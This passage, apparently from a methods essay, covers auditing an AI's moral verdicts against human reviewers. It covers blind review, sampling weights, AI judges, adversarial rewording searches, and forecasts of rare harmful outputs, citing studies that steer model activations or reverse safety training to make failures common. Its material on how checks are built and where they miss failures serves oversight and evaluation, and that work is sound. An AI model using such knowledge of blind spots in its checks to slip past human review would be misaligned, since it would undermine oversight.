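Suppose the AI says the mother did nothing wrong. In the first step, before seeing the AI's verdict, 60 of 100 reviewers say she did wrong. After seeing the verdict, 48 do, and after reading the reasons, 50 do. Under a majority rule, the verdict diverges from the blind answers, but it would have passed if the organisers had recorded only the later ones. The organisers should therefore calculate the divergence rate from the blind answers. If they also ask reviewers in the first step which answers they could accept, they can apply an acceptance rule to the blind answers too.

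The later answers are still useful. A reviewer who changes her mind after reading the reasons may have learned of a consideration she had overlooked, or she may have gone along with the AI. To tell these apart, the organisers can show a random half of the reviewers the opposite verdict with an equally careful argument, and warn everyone beforehand that some answers are not the AI's. If reviewers move towards whichever answer they see, they are following the verdict. If they move towards only one of the answers, the reasons given for it are probably part of why they changed their minds.

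Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. If so, the second and third steps would understate how persuasive the AI is to an ordinary user. The protocol also takes longer. The organisers could save time by sending only disagreements to the later steps, but reviewers would soon realise that seeing a verdict meant they had disagreed with it, so some cases where the reviewer and the AI agree should go through all three steps too.

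### Keeping reviewers alert

People tend to miss rare things they are looking for, as students did in the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, but that result applies only partly to moral cases. The students made quick visual decisions, and a medical label settled whether they were right. A moral case is a paragraph or more of text, and it is often hard because the reviewer has to weigh the facts rather than spot them. The closest parallel is a reviewer who begins to skim after reading and approving hundreds of sensible verdicts.

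Blind-first review should reduce this problem because the reviewer answers every case herself, both answers are common, and someone else looks for divergences. She can still get tired or careless. Short sessions help, and they also spread the work over more people. The raters in the study by Rastogi and colleagues judged about 50 images each, took 37 minutes on average and earned $22.50. At that rate, 1,000 readings would cost about $450, though moral cases would probably take longer to read.

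Planted cases measure how much reviewers miss. The organisers take a case on which a large panel was almost unanimous, attach the opposite verdict, and mix it in with the real ones. If reviewers object to 40 of 50 planted verdicts, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. That is precise enough to show that the group is paying attention, but not to grade individuals who saw two or three planted cases each. The estimate will be too high if the planted verdicts are easier to spot than real divergences. Planting many of them would also make divergences seem common and change how people judge the other cases. The organisers must leave the planted cases out of the divergence rate.

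A planted case can also test whether reviewers read carefully in the blind step. For example, the story about the mother might mention near the end that her son had asked her to look at his messages. Someone who still answers "wrong" may have skimmed. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks to identify careless raters. They kept these raters in the published data but excluded them from their main results. A spot check should base such exclusions on factual questions, such as who had asked for what, because excluding people for unusual moral answers would remove the minorities whose views it needs.

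### Letting people reconsider

Even an attentive reviewer may treat two similar cases differently without noticing. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether people correct such inconsistencies when given the chance. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. In the first round, 62% of the paired ratings differed by at least a point. In the second, participants narrowed 63% of these gaps, including 46% that they closed completely. They left 30% unchanged and widened 7%.

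Participants closed 52% of the gaps when they saw both cases on one screen, compared with 38% when the cases appeared separately. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent brought no significant further improvement. The benefit of seeing both cases together may explain why the philosophers' 15-second pause had so little effect, since the prompt asked them to imagine other versions of a case but didn't show them one.

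A consistent judgment can still be wrong, since someone who first condemns one of two equivalent acts can become consistent by condemning both or by excusing both. Some participants may also have matched their answers because the layout prompted them to. Still, the results suggest a simple way to have lay reviewers deliberate. After the blind answer, the organisers can show a second version of the case with an irrelevant detail changed, such as a father in place of the mother, and let the reviewer revise either answer. They should also keep the original answers and decide beforehand whether the reference standard is people's first reaction or their reconsidered view.

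## Should cases be drawn at random or searched for?

A random draw of verdicts shows how common divergences are, but if they are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on verdicts that nobody disputes. A search turns up more divergences but can't show how common they are. Most checks need both methods, and the organisers should report the two sets of results separately.

### What each method can prove

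| How the organisers choose cases | If reviewers find divergences | If reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random: every verdict has the same chance | An estimate of the overall rate | An upper bound on the rate |
| Stratified: random draws within groups of known size | An estimate for each group and, after weighting, overall | An upper bound for each group |
| Steered: unequal but known chances, guided by scores | An estimate of the overall rate, after weighting | An upper bound that depends on the lowest chance |
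| Adversarial: people or programs look for likely divergences | Proof that such verdicts exist | Only that this search failed |

Organisers can estimate a rate with the first three methods because they know each verdict's chance of selection and can correct for it. They can't do this with the fourth, because nobody knows the chance that a searcher will find a given verdict.

Suppose a reviewer searches for bad answers and finds one that excuses a father for hitting his son. She now knows that the AI can give such answers, but not whether it gives one a month or 10,000. If she wrote the question herself, users may never have asked it. The answer may still be bad enough to justify action.

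### Weighting the cases

The correction for unequal chances is called inverse-probability weighting. Each sampled case counts as one divided by its probability of selection, so a case drawn with a probability of 1% counts as 100. It stands for itself and for 99 similar cases that nobody read. If N is the number of verdicts in the stream and π is a case's probability of selection, then

estimated divergence rate = (1/N) × Σ (over sampled cases that diverge) 1/π

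Suppose the AI reports its confidence in each answer, and of the month's million answers, 50,000 are doubtful and 950,000 are confident. The organisers draw 500 at random from each group. A doubtful answer has a 1% chance of being drawn, so each one drawn represents 100. A confident answer has a chance of about 0.05%, so each one drawn represents 1,900. Reviewers find 25 divergences among the 500 doubtful answers and one among the 500 confident ones.

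Without weights, 26 divergences in 1,000 cases would suggest a rate of 2.6%. With weights, 25 of those divergences represent 100 answers each and the other represents 1,900, which gives an estimate of 4,400 divergent answers in the month, or 0.44%. The unweighted figure is almost six times too high because the organisers deliberately sampled doubtful answers at a higher rate than the rest.

The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The single divergence among the confident answers accounts for 1,900 of the 4,400. If the sample had happened to include none of these, the estimate would have been 0.25%, and with two it would have been 0.63%.

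Every verdict also needs some minimum probability of selection. If the organisers read only doubtful answers, weighting cannot correct for the absence of confident ones. A tiny probability is nearly as bad as zero, because an answer with a one in 100,000 chance of selection would count as 100,000 answers. Finding a single divergence of this kind would raise the estimated rate by ten percentage points.

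If every answer has at least a 0.05% chance of being reviewed, no reviewed answer counts as more than 2,000 answers, so finding one bad answer can't move the estimate by more than 0.2 percentage points. This minimum uses about half of the 1,000 reviews, since 0.05% of a million answers is 500.

The floor also determines how much organisers can conclude from a clean sample. In the worst case, every divergent answer has the lowest chance of selection, 0.0005. If there are K of them and the organisers draw each answer independently, the chance of missing them all is (1 − 0.0005)^K, which falls to 5% when K is about 6,000. So although steering makes a check better at finding divergences, a clean steered sample of 1,000 only bounds the rate at 0.6%, the same as 500 random cases would, while 1,000 random cases would bound it at 0.3%.

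### Where to spend the reviews

Stratified sampling requires a decision about how many cases to read in each group. Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the stream, so the doubtful answers, which are 5% of the total, get 5% of the reviews. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more reviews to groups whose results vary more:

reviews in a group ∝ number of verdicts in the group × √(p(1 − p))

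Here p is the divergence rate within the group. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result. It is close to zero when almost no verdicts diverge and largest when half do.

Suppose the true rates are 5% among doubtful answers and 0.2% among confident ones. The table compares four ways of dividing 1,000 reviews.

| Doubtful / confident answers reviewed | Divergences found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate (percentage points) |
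|---|---|---|
| 50 / 950 (proportional) | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 204 / 796 (Neyman) | 12 | 0.17 |
| 500 / 500 (equal) | 26 | 0.20 |
| 900 / 100 | 45 | 0.43 |

The last design finds ten times as many divergences as the first but measures the overall rate only half as precisely. Doubtful answers are 25 times as likely as the others to diverge, but Neyman allocation makes them only about five times as likely to be sampled. It samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation, which for rare events grows with the square root of the rate.

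The organisers don't know these rates in advance. They can estimate them from a pilot or from last month's check, but a poor estimate can remove much of the gain.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much allocation matters on questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 hard multiple-choice questions, gave its confidence in each answer, and got 80.5% right. The researchers sorted the answers into confidence bands and simulated 5,000 human audits of 200 answers each. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 4.56 points when every band got the same number of checks. Neyman allocation was only slightly better than proportional allocation, at 2.41 points, even though the simulation used the true variation in each band, which a real auditor would not know.

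The standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for a plain random sample of 200. Sorting by confidence therefore helped a little under proportional allocation, but equal allocation was much worse than not sorting. Few answers had low confidence, so equal allocation put most of the checks in small bands and too few in the large ones.

The AI's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this method to work. In a second test, which used images, all eight models that Choi and colleagues tried were overconfident, one by almost 60 points. The estimates were still sound, because the researchers used confidence only to sort the answers into bands and then drew at random within each band.

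An AI's confidence may be a poor guide to where its moral verdicts diverge from most people's. An AI with a settled view that most people reject will state it confidently, so its most systematic divergences may be among the answers that seem safest. Proportional allocation does no harm in that case, but sampling mostly doubtful answers makes reviewers more likely to miss those divergences.

Steering can also fail if it relies on unstable human answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices between pairs of cases, each described by a list of features. A program used each person's earlier choices to pick the next pair, so as to learn that person's priorities faster. This worked when the choices were only slightly noisy. When the simulated people changed their priorities drastically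 and the cases had many features, it did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse. The simulation tested learning preferences rather than estimating a rate. In a spot check, known selection probabilities would keep the estimate sound, but the organisers could waste reviews by choosing cases based on answers that people no longer give.

### How AI scores can set the odds

Some newer methods let AI scores decide how likely each item is to reach a person. The general principle, as Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) put it in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, is to treat AI predictions as potentially informative and human answers as the gold standard. A recent method from Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, estimates the average of human labels in five steps:

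1. Inexpensive AI judges score every item as it arrives. A statistical model, trained on the human labels collected so far, uses the scores to predict what a person would say and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The program turns the uncertainty into an audit probability. Items with a less predictable human label get a higher probability, but no item falls below a fixed floor, and the average must stay within the budget. At the start, until people have labelled at least 30 items, every item has the same probability.
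3. A random draw decides whether a person labels the item. The probability may depend on the AI scores and on earlier labels, but not on the label the person is about to give.
4. The human labels correct the predictions, with more weight for items that had a low audit probability.
5. The program updates its interval for the average, and the organisers stop once the interval is narrow enough.

In its simplest form, the fourth step gives each item the value

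value = g if nobody audits the item

value = g + (y − g)/π if someone does

where g is the prediction, y is the human label and π is the audit probability. Suppose a verdict diverges, so that y is 1, but the prediction gives it only a 10% chance of diverging, and the audit probability is 20%. If nobody audits it, its value is 0.1. If someone does, its value is 0.1 + 0.9/0.2, or 4.6. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6, which is exactly 1, the right answer. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

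To compute the interval, the program places imaginary bets against every candidate value of the average, starting with a stake of 1 for each. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, and a series of fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The program drops a candidate from the interval once the stake against it has grown to 20, so the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped, however often the organisers look at the results and whenever they stop.

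Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. They estimated how often one AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the same reply as the person, which was about 62% of the time. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, the method needed about 870 human labels on average, roughly 21% fewer than the 1,100 or so needed by the best rival method. It needed 483 labels rather than 566 on news articles that people had labelled as left, centre or right, and 616 rather than 742 on headlines labelled as real or misinformation.

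All of these figures include the extra labels needed to allow stopping at any time. An organisation that fixes its sample size in advance needs only about 360 random labels, and no AI, to get an ordinary interval ten points wide around 62%. The freedom to stop early is useful if results arrive continuously and managers keep looking at them. For a monthly check of a planned size, it adds more labels than the AI scores save.

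In one of the simulations, sending people the cases on which several AI judges disagreed required markedly more labels than giving every item the same chance of selection. Picking items for which the judges' average uncertainty was high did about as well as equal chances. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels because it followed uncertainty in the human labels instead of uncertainty in the machines. Selecting cases by disagreement looks even less promising for moral verdicts, since leading models tend to agree with one another more than people do, and a bias they all share would produce no disagreement to detect.

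These savings may not carry over to a spot check of moral verdicts. The test sets contained known answers, preference choices or category labels, not moral verdicts. The averages were also between 52% and 62%, and an interval ten points wide is too wide to tell whether 0.2% or 1% of verdicts diverge. At such low rates, the saving depends on whether sorting cases by score puts most of the divergences in a small group. In the earlier example of doubtful and confident answers, the best allocation is as precise as a plain random sample about 50% larger. If the scores had been unrelated to divergence, it would have been no more precise than a plain random sample of the same size.

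The method also assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the stream doesn't change. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Steering sends reviewers more of the cases with unpredictable answers, and they probably raise the most false flags on those cases.

### Can an AI judge save human reviews?

A more ambitious plan is to have an AI judge read a huge number of verdicts, and to use people only to measure how often the judge errs. The organisers would then correct the judge's count with the same misclassification formula they would use for human reviewers. The judge can read all million answers, so sampling error almost disappears. The remaining uncertainty is about the judge's error rates, and reducing it takes human labels.

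Choi and colleagues worked out when this saves human effort. They divided the number of labels that a direct random audit needs by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision. With s and f now standing for the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate, their ratio is

p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]²

The judge saves labels only if this is above 1. It was above 1 for 6 of 56 model-judge pairings in the test with 8,000 questions, and for none in the test with images.

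Judges that were usually right did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time when it judged a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and needed about 30% fewer labels than a direct audit. A judge that approves nearly everything will usually be right when most answers are correct, but it does little to separate good answers from bad ones.

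Rare divergences make this problem much worse. If 1% of verdicts diverge, a judge that approves everything is right 99% of the time. Under the formula, an audit using a judge with s = 90% and f = 10% would need about 14 times as many human labels as a direct audit. With the same sensitivity, the judge would save labels only if its false-flag rate were below about 0.75%, or about 0.08% if 0.1% of verdicts diverged. Both thresholds are lower than the divergence rate being measured.

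Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the organisers already have plenty of confirmed divergences on which to test the judge. If 1% of verdicts diverge, people would have to read about 5,000 random verdicts to collect 50 divergences, and that reading would already give them a good estimate without the judge.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reached a similar conclusion about pass-or-fail tests, which try to show that the failure rate is below some limit. They allow for the judge's calibration on an ordinary random sample. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.2%, their condition implies that even a judge that never raised a false flag would have to catch more than 96% of divergences to beat a direct test by people, because the calibration sample would contain too few divergences to measure the judge's sensitivity well. The exact threshold is uncertain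 because their approximations become less reliable when failures are rare. They also caution that a statistically valid certificate inherits any bias in the human labels and does not prove moral correctness.

Another option is to let the AI judge decide only when its confidence is high. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had AI judges assess answers to factual questions. When a judge's confidence was low, it searched the web and tried again. If its confidence was still low, it gave no verdict and marked the case for human review. The researchers didn't carry out that review.

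A spot check that worked this way would still need random human checks of the cases the judge decided with high confidence, because reviewers who saw only the cases it referred to them would learn nothing about its mistakes on the others. Badshah and colleagues set their confidence thresholds using questions with known answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the limit on errors depends on those questions.

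An AI judge is more useful for searching than for measuring. It can read every verdict and flag a few hundred suspicious ones, and people can then decide which of them really diverge. Its false flags waste some reviews but don't distort any estimate, and nobody has to calibrate it first.

### Searching by rewording

Another way to search is to ask the same moral question in different words and see whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask who was in the wrong. An AI rewrote each post in several ways, and four models from 2024 and 2025 judged the original and the new versions. A verdict "flipped" if it changed from one of five categories to another, such as from blaming the narrator to blaming nobody.

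Surface changes, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. But when the researchers asked the models the unchanged question three times, the verdicts varied in 4 to 13% of cases, so the surface changes had no clear effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Such a test needs to repeat the original question as a control.

Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above that background level. The effect was largest, at 27.3%, when the story changed from "I" to "the main person". But viewpoint may not be the whole explanation, because a version that kept the first person and mainly replaced the forum's slang with a neutral question about fault still flipped 21.3%. Each version also came with its own instructions to the model, and in a separate test, changing only the order or placement of the instructions flipped about 23%.

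The format of the answer mattered even more. When the models received only the story, without a request for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Some of this drop may come from errors in classifying free-form advice, since two people who sorted a sample of the replies into the five categories agreed on only 66% of them. Still, a search should ask questions in the form that real users choose, because it may otherwise miss faults that users encounter and find others that they never would.

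Most of the flips were in unclear cases. Across all the rewritten stories, 54% of verdicts that had blamed nobody flipped, compared with 9% of those that had blamed only the other person. Rewording is therefore an efficient way to find cases where the AI's verdict is unstable. It will not find a divergence that the AI repeats every time, such as always telling adult children they owe their parents nothing.

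### Searching harder

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had earlier used consistency to test chess programs that play better than any person, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Nobody could say whether a program's evaluation of a position was right, but turning the board around should not have changed it. If the evaluation did change, at least one of the two had to be wrong, though the test couldn't show which.

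The researchers first tested random positions, then ran a search that kept altering the positions that produced the largest contradictions. The search found up to nine times as many serious failures, but it found small contradictions in only 9% of positions, compared with 15% in the random sample. The failure rate in a searched set can therefore be higher or lower than the ordinary rate, depending on what counts as a failure.

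The same study used an older language model that predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. That kind of search requires access to the model's internal workings, which its developer has but outside reviewers usually don't. As Fluri and colleagues point out, finding no bugs does not mean that none exist.

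### What does a flip mean?

When a verdict flips between two versions of a story, the organisers know which case to check, but people still have to decide whether anything is wrong, because the two versions may not be morally equivalent. Two people checked 100 of the stories rewritten for van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But the researchers concede that a change of viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are.

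In one of their cases, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. Most of the models blamed nobody. When the man ended his story by insisting that he had done nothing wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three of the four blamed him. This could be an arbitrary reaction to one sentence, but some people might also judge him more harshly because the sentence suggests that he hasn't considered her side.

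To find out whether people's answers also shift, the organisers can show the two versions to different groups. Sauter and Schirmer designed their human survey this way. Each participant saw only one version of a scenario, so nobody could notice the difference and make their answers consistent. If people's answers shift as the AI's do, the flip is not a divergence from human views. Detecting a shift from 60% to 40% with 80% power takes about 95 people per version, so the comparison is practical for a pattern that keeps recurring, but not for every flip.

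Whether a flip counts as a divergence also depends on the rule. In the case of the mother who read her son's messages, the panel might split 60–40 on both wordings, while the AI condemns her in one and excuses her in the other. One of the AI's verdicts then contradicts the majority, but neither diverges under an acceptance rule with a 20% threshold. Under a spread rule, an AI that flipped on 40% of rewordings might match the panel better than one that never flipped. The flip still matters to users, because the advice they get depends on how they phrase the question.

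Some changes are easier to interpret because they should push the verdict in only one direction. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. A similar test of moral judgment could add that the mother forwarded her son's messages to his classmates. If the AI condemned her for reading them but excused her for reading and forwarding them, few people would defend both verdicts. People would still have to confirm that the added detail makes the act worse, and then decide which verdict to correct.

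### How to split 1,000 reviews

Suppose the organisers can pay for 1,000 first reviews, and a panel confirms any divergence before it counts. A reasonable plan is to draw 600 cases at random from the whole stream and use the other 400 reviews for targeted cases, such as verdicts that an AI judge flags, pairs of reworded questions on which the verdict flipped, and questions that reviewers write themselves.

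If reviewers find no divergence in the 600 randomly drawn cases, the rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, or about 0.55% if they catch only nine divergences in ten. Drawing all 1,000 cases at random would have lowered the first figure to 0.3%. That difference is modest, and accepting it leaves 400 reviews for deliberately seeking out divergences. Cutting the random part to 300 would raise the bound to 1%, which is not worthwhile unless the organisers already know that the rate is low.

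| Random part (600 cases) | Targeted part (400 cases) | What the organisers can report |
|---|---|---|
| No divergences | None | The rate is below about 0.5%, and this search found nothing |
| No divergences | 12 | The rate is below about 0.5%, and the AI does give these 12 bad answers |
| 3 | 12 | The rate is about 0.5% and could be as high as 1.3%, with 12 further examples |

In the table, "bad" means only that the answers diverge from the reference standard. The second row is not contradictory, because a rate just under 0.5% would still allow almost 5,000 divergent answers a month. The organisers must not add the two parts together. Twelve divergences in 1,000 reviews would look like a rate of 1.2%, but that figure depends on the searchers' skill as well as on the AI.

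The random and targeted cases can be combined into one estimate if the organisers also draw the targeted cases with known probabilities. In the earlier example, they could draw all 400 targeted cases at random from the 50,000 doubtful answers. With proper weights, the combined sample would have a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points, slightly better than that of 1,000 purely random cases, and would contain about 23 divergences on average instead of four or five. But all 400 targeted reviews would go to answers that the AI itself had marked as doubtful. Keeping about 100 of them for open-ended searching would let people look for divergences that no score identifies.

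Reviewers should not know whether a case was drawn at random or searched for. If they see the targeted cases as a separate batch, they will expect trouble there and may read the random ones less carefully. But mixing the two makes divergences more common than they are among the random cases alone, which can shift reviewers' standards. If the organisers plan to correct the random part for false flags, they should measure the false-flag rate on the same mixture.

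## Can a rare but systematic divergence be caught?

An AI's verdicts can diverge very rarely overall but almost every time someone asks one particular kind of question. A few thousand readings can catch this pattern if the organisers have sorted the verdicts into groups and most of the affected cases fall into one of them. If the affected cases are spread across all the groups, finding the pattern is largely luck.

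### Scattered or concentrated

Suppose that 500 of the month's million questions, or 0.05%, are about promises to someone who has since died. For example, a daughter promised her father never to sell his house and now wants to sell it to pay for a holiday. A panel would usually say that selling would be wrong, but in 80% of such cases the AI's answer is that the promise no longer counts. That makes 400 divergent verdicts a month, or 0.04% of all questions.

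An AI's 400 divergent verdicts a month could be scattered across unrelated questions, such as one about a loan and another about a neighbour's fence, or concentrated among bereaved people. The overall rate would be the same, but any user would have a one in 2,500 chance of getting a divergent verdict in the scattered case, while in the concentrated case bereaved people would get one four times out of five and everyone else would get none. Concentrated divergence pushes a whole group the same way, and it probably has a single cause that the developer can find and correct.

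A random sample is a poor way to find a rare but systematic divergence. In 3,000 random cases, the organisers can expect 1.5 cases about promises to the dead and 1.2 divergences, and they have a 70% chance of drawing at least one divergence. With a false-flag rate of 10%, they would also get about 300 false flags. A second reader could cut these to about 30 and a panel could settle the rest, but the organisers couldn't tell from a single confirmed divergence whether it was part of a pattern.

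Two confirmed divergences about promises to the dead would be much stronger evidence of a systematic divergence than one, because two unrelated divergences would rarely concern the same narrow subject. A sample of 3,000 cases has only a 34% chance of containing two. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 11,900 cases, even if reviewers missed nothing.

### Dividing the stream into topics

The organisers can do better by sorting the stream into 500 topics and drawing five random cases from each, which takes 2,500 readings. An AI classifier can do the sorting. The sample then includes five cases about promises to the dead, although that topic is only a quarter of the average size. A random sample of 3,000 has less than a 2% chance of including five or more.

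Take the reviewers of the earlier example, who flag 90% of divergent verdicts and 10% of the others. In the bad topic, the probability that a reviewer flags a case is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. In an ordinary topic it is 0.10. If q is this probability, the chance of at least k flags in five cases is

P(at least k flags) = Σ (from j = k to 5) of [5! / (j!(5 − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(5 − j)

| Flags needed, out of five | Chance of catching the bad topic | Ordinary topics raised by chance, on average |
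|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 89% | 4 |
| 2 | 98% | 41 |

If reviewers read five cases from each topic, they are as likely to catch divergence in a topic with 50 questions a month as in one with 50,000, provided the AI diverges equally often in both. This is the main advantage over a random sample, which covers each topic only in proportion to its size. However, the estimate of the overall divergence rate is less precise, because even the few large topics contribute only five cases each.

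### Five hundred chances of a false alarm

An ordinary topic gets four or more flags out of five about once in 2,200 tries. If the organisers had suspected that topic beforehand, four flags would be strong evidence against it. But they are checking 499 ordinary topics, so there is a 21% chance that at least one will reach four flags by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A conventional test with a 5% error rate, applied to every topic, would pick out about 25 topics in a month when nothing was wrong.

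The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. Allowing 5% over 500 topics leaves 0.01% for each, and with five cases per topic, a topic meets that standard only if all five are flagged. The check would then miss the bad topic 78% of the time. Drawing ten cases per topic and requiring six flags would catch it 91% of the time, with a 7% chance of wrongly singling out at least one ordinary topic, but would take 5,000 readings.

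Treating the first round as a screen takes fewer readings. The organisers follow up every topic with three or more flags, about five topics in all, and have reviewers read 20 new cases from each. In the second round, the bad topic should draw about 15 flags and an ordinary one about two. If the organisers require eight flags, an ordinary topic reaches that number once in 2,400 tries, and the bad topic almost always does. The whole check catches the bad topic 89% of the time and takes about 2,600 readings, fewer than the random sample that would probably have shown one divergence or none.

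The second round has to use fresh cases and count only those. The organisers chose the topics because they had many flags, and an ordinary topic can get many flags by chance, so including the original flags could make it look divergent.

If a divergence persists, reviewers get another chance to catch it every month. If their errors are independent from one month to the next, two rounds of screening catch the bad topic about 99% of the time.

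### Contested topics need their own baseline

These figures unrealistically assume that reviewers raise false flags equally often in every topic. If people split 60–40 on every case in a topic and the AI always sides with the majority, none of its verdicts diverge under a majority rule, but 40% of reviewers will object to each one. That topic has a 32% chance of getting three or more flags.

If half the topics are clear and half contested, with the false-flag rates used earlier (1% for clear topics and 19% for contested ones), the three-flag rule picks out about 13 ordinary topics instead of four, nearly all of them contested. The rule is also too strict for clear topics, where even two flags out of five would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

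The organisers should therefore compare each topic's flags with the number they would expect in that topic. They can estimate that number from the topic's flag rate in earlier months if the divergence arrives with a new version of the model, but not if it has always been there, because the earlier rate already includes the flags it caused. It is safer to group the topics by how much people disagree about them and measure each group's false-flag rate with control cases.

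The five cases from a topic should also go to five different people. If one strict reviewer with a false-flag rate of 30% read all five, an ordinary topic would have a 16% chance of getting three or more flags, and the organisers would investigate it only because the reviewer was strict.

### If the bad cases cut across the topics

Now suppose the AI agrees with people about promises to the dead but gives stepchildren's interests much less weight than they do. Questions about stepchildren come up under inheritance, discipline, school fees and holidays. If 500 divergent cases are spread evenly over the 500 topics, each topic contains about one, and no topic's flag rate rises noticeably. The 2,500 readings then have a 63% chance of including at least one divergence, about the same as a random sample of that size.

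In between, a topic may include the kind of case where the AI often diverges along with many other cases. The table assumes that the AI diverges in 80% of cases of that kind and in none of the others.

| Share of the topic's cases that are of the bad kind | Divergence rate in the topic | Chance of three or more flags out of five |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 89% |
| Half | 40% | 35% |
| A quarter | 20% | 11% |
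| A tenth | 8% | 3% |
| None | 0% | 0.9% |

A small error in how the classifier separates topics can therefore make the check much less effective. If the classifier puts promises to the dead in a larger topic about wills and funerals, the check will probably miss a divergence limited to those promises.

The organisers can sort the stream in several ways, such as by subject, by who is affected or by how the people are related. Each new sorting needs its own draw of cases, because the 2,500 readings they already have would contain only one or two about stepchildren. Ten sortings would take 25,000 readings before any follow-up.

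Adversarial search can give reviewers a better idea of where to look. If a reviewer changes "son" to "stepson" in one question and the verdict flips, that suggests checking the slice of questions about stepchildren. Twenty random cases from that slice are enough to show whether the AI usually diverges there. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of the slice, which calls for people with varied experience of the questions users ask.

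### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

Some researchers try to estimate how often an AI will fail even when the sample contains no failures. Their methods get more information from each question than a yes or no.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a question's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A question that produces a harmful answer once in 500 tries usually looks safe if someone asks it once, but its elicitation probability of 0.2% helps in estimating how high p may be for the worst questions.

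The forecasting method converts each question's probability, p, into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to a larger number of questions.

In a simplified example with invented figures, one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Where p is that chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst question in 10,000 should have about a 4.6% chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

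The main tests used AI-written requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst request were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests was too low 72% of the time. The models date from 2024, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on their age.

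An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but it is coarse. In the running example, a factor of ten is the difference between 400 and 4,000 bad answers a month.

The method also works better when slightly risky questions shade into very risky ones than when the risk is confined to a separate topic. A test of 900 random questions has only a 36% chance of including any about promises to the dead. If it includes none, the forecast rests entirely on other questions, where the AI may behave well. Extrapolating from those would not reveal a topic on which it diverges 80% of the time. Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

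### Estimating very small probabilities

Related work estimates the probability of a rare output directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models and a very simple kind of output, a particular next word or word fragment. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce that output, then corrected the estimate for having searched, generally did best.

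That correction is called importance sampling, and the weights for steered samples use the same idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a given question. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights the results. If a harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as 1/2,000 of an answer.

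Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model still fails after training has made the failure rare. They compare the model before and after that training, reverse the change and exaggerate the reversal until the failure is common, then measure how quickly the failure rate drops as they move back towards the real model. In one example, a model had learned to avoid an insecure way of comparing passwords, and an exaggerated version failed in 124 of 1,024 answers. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method needed about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

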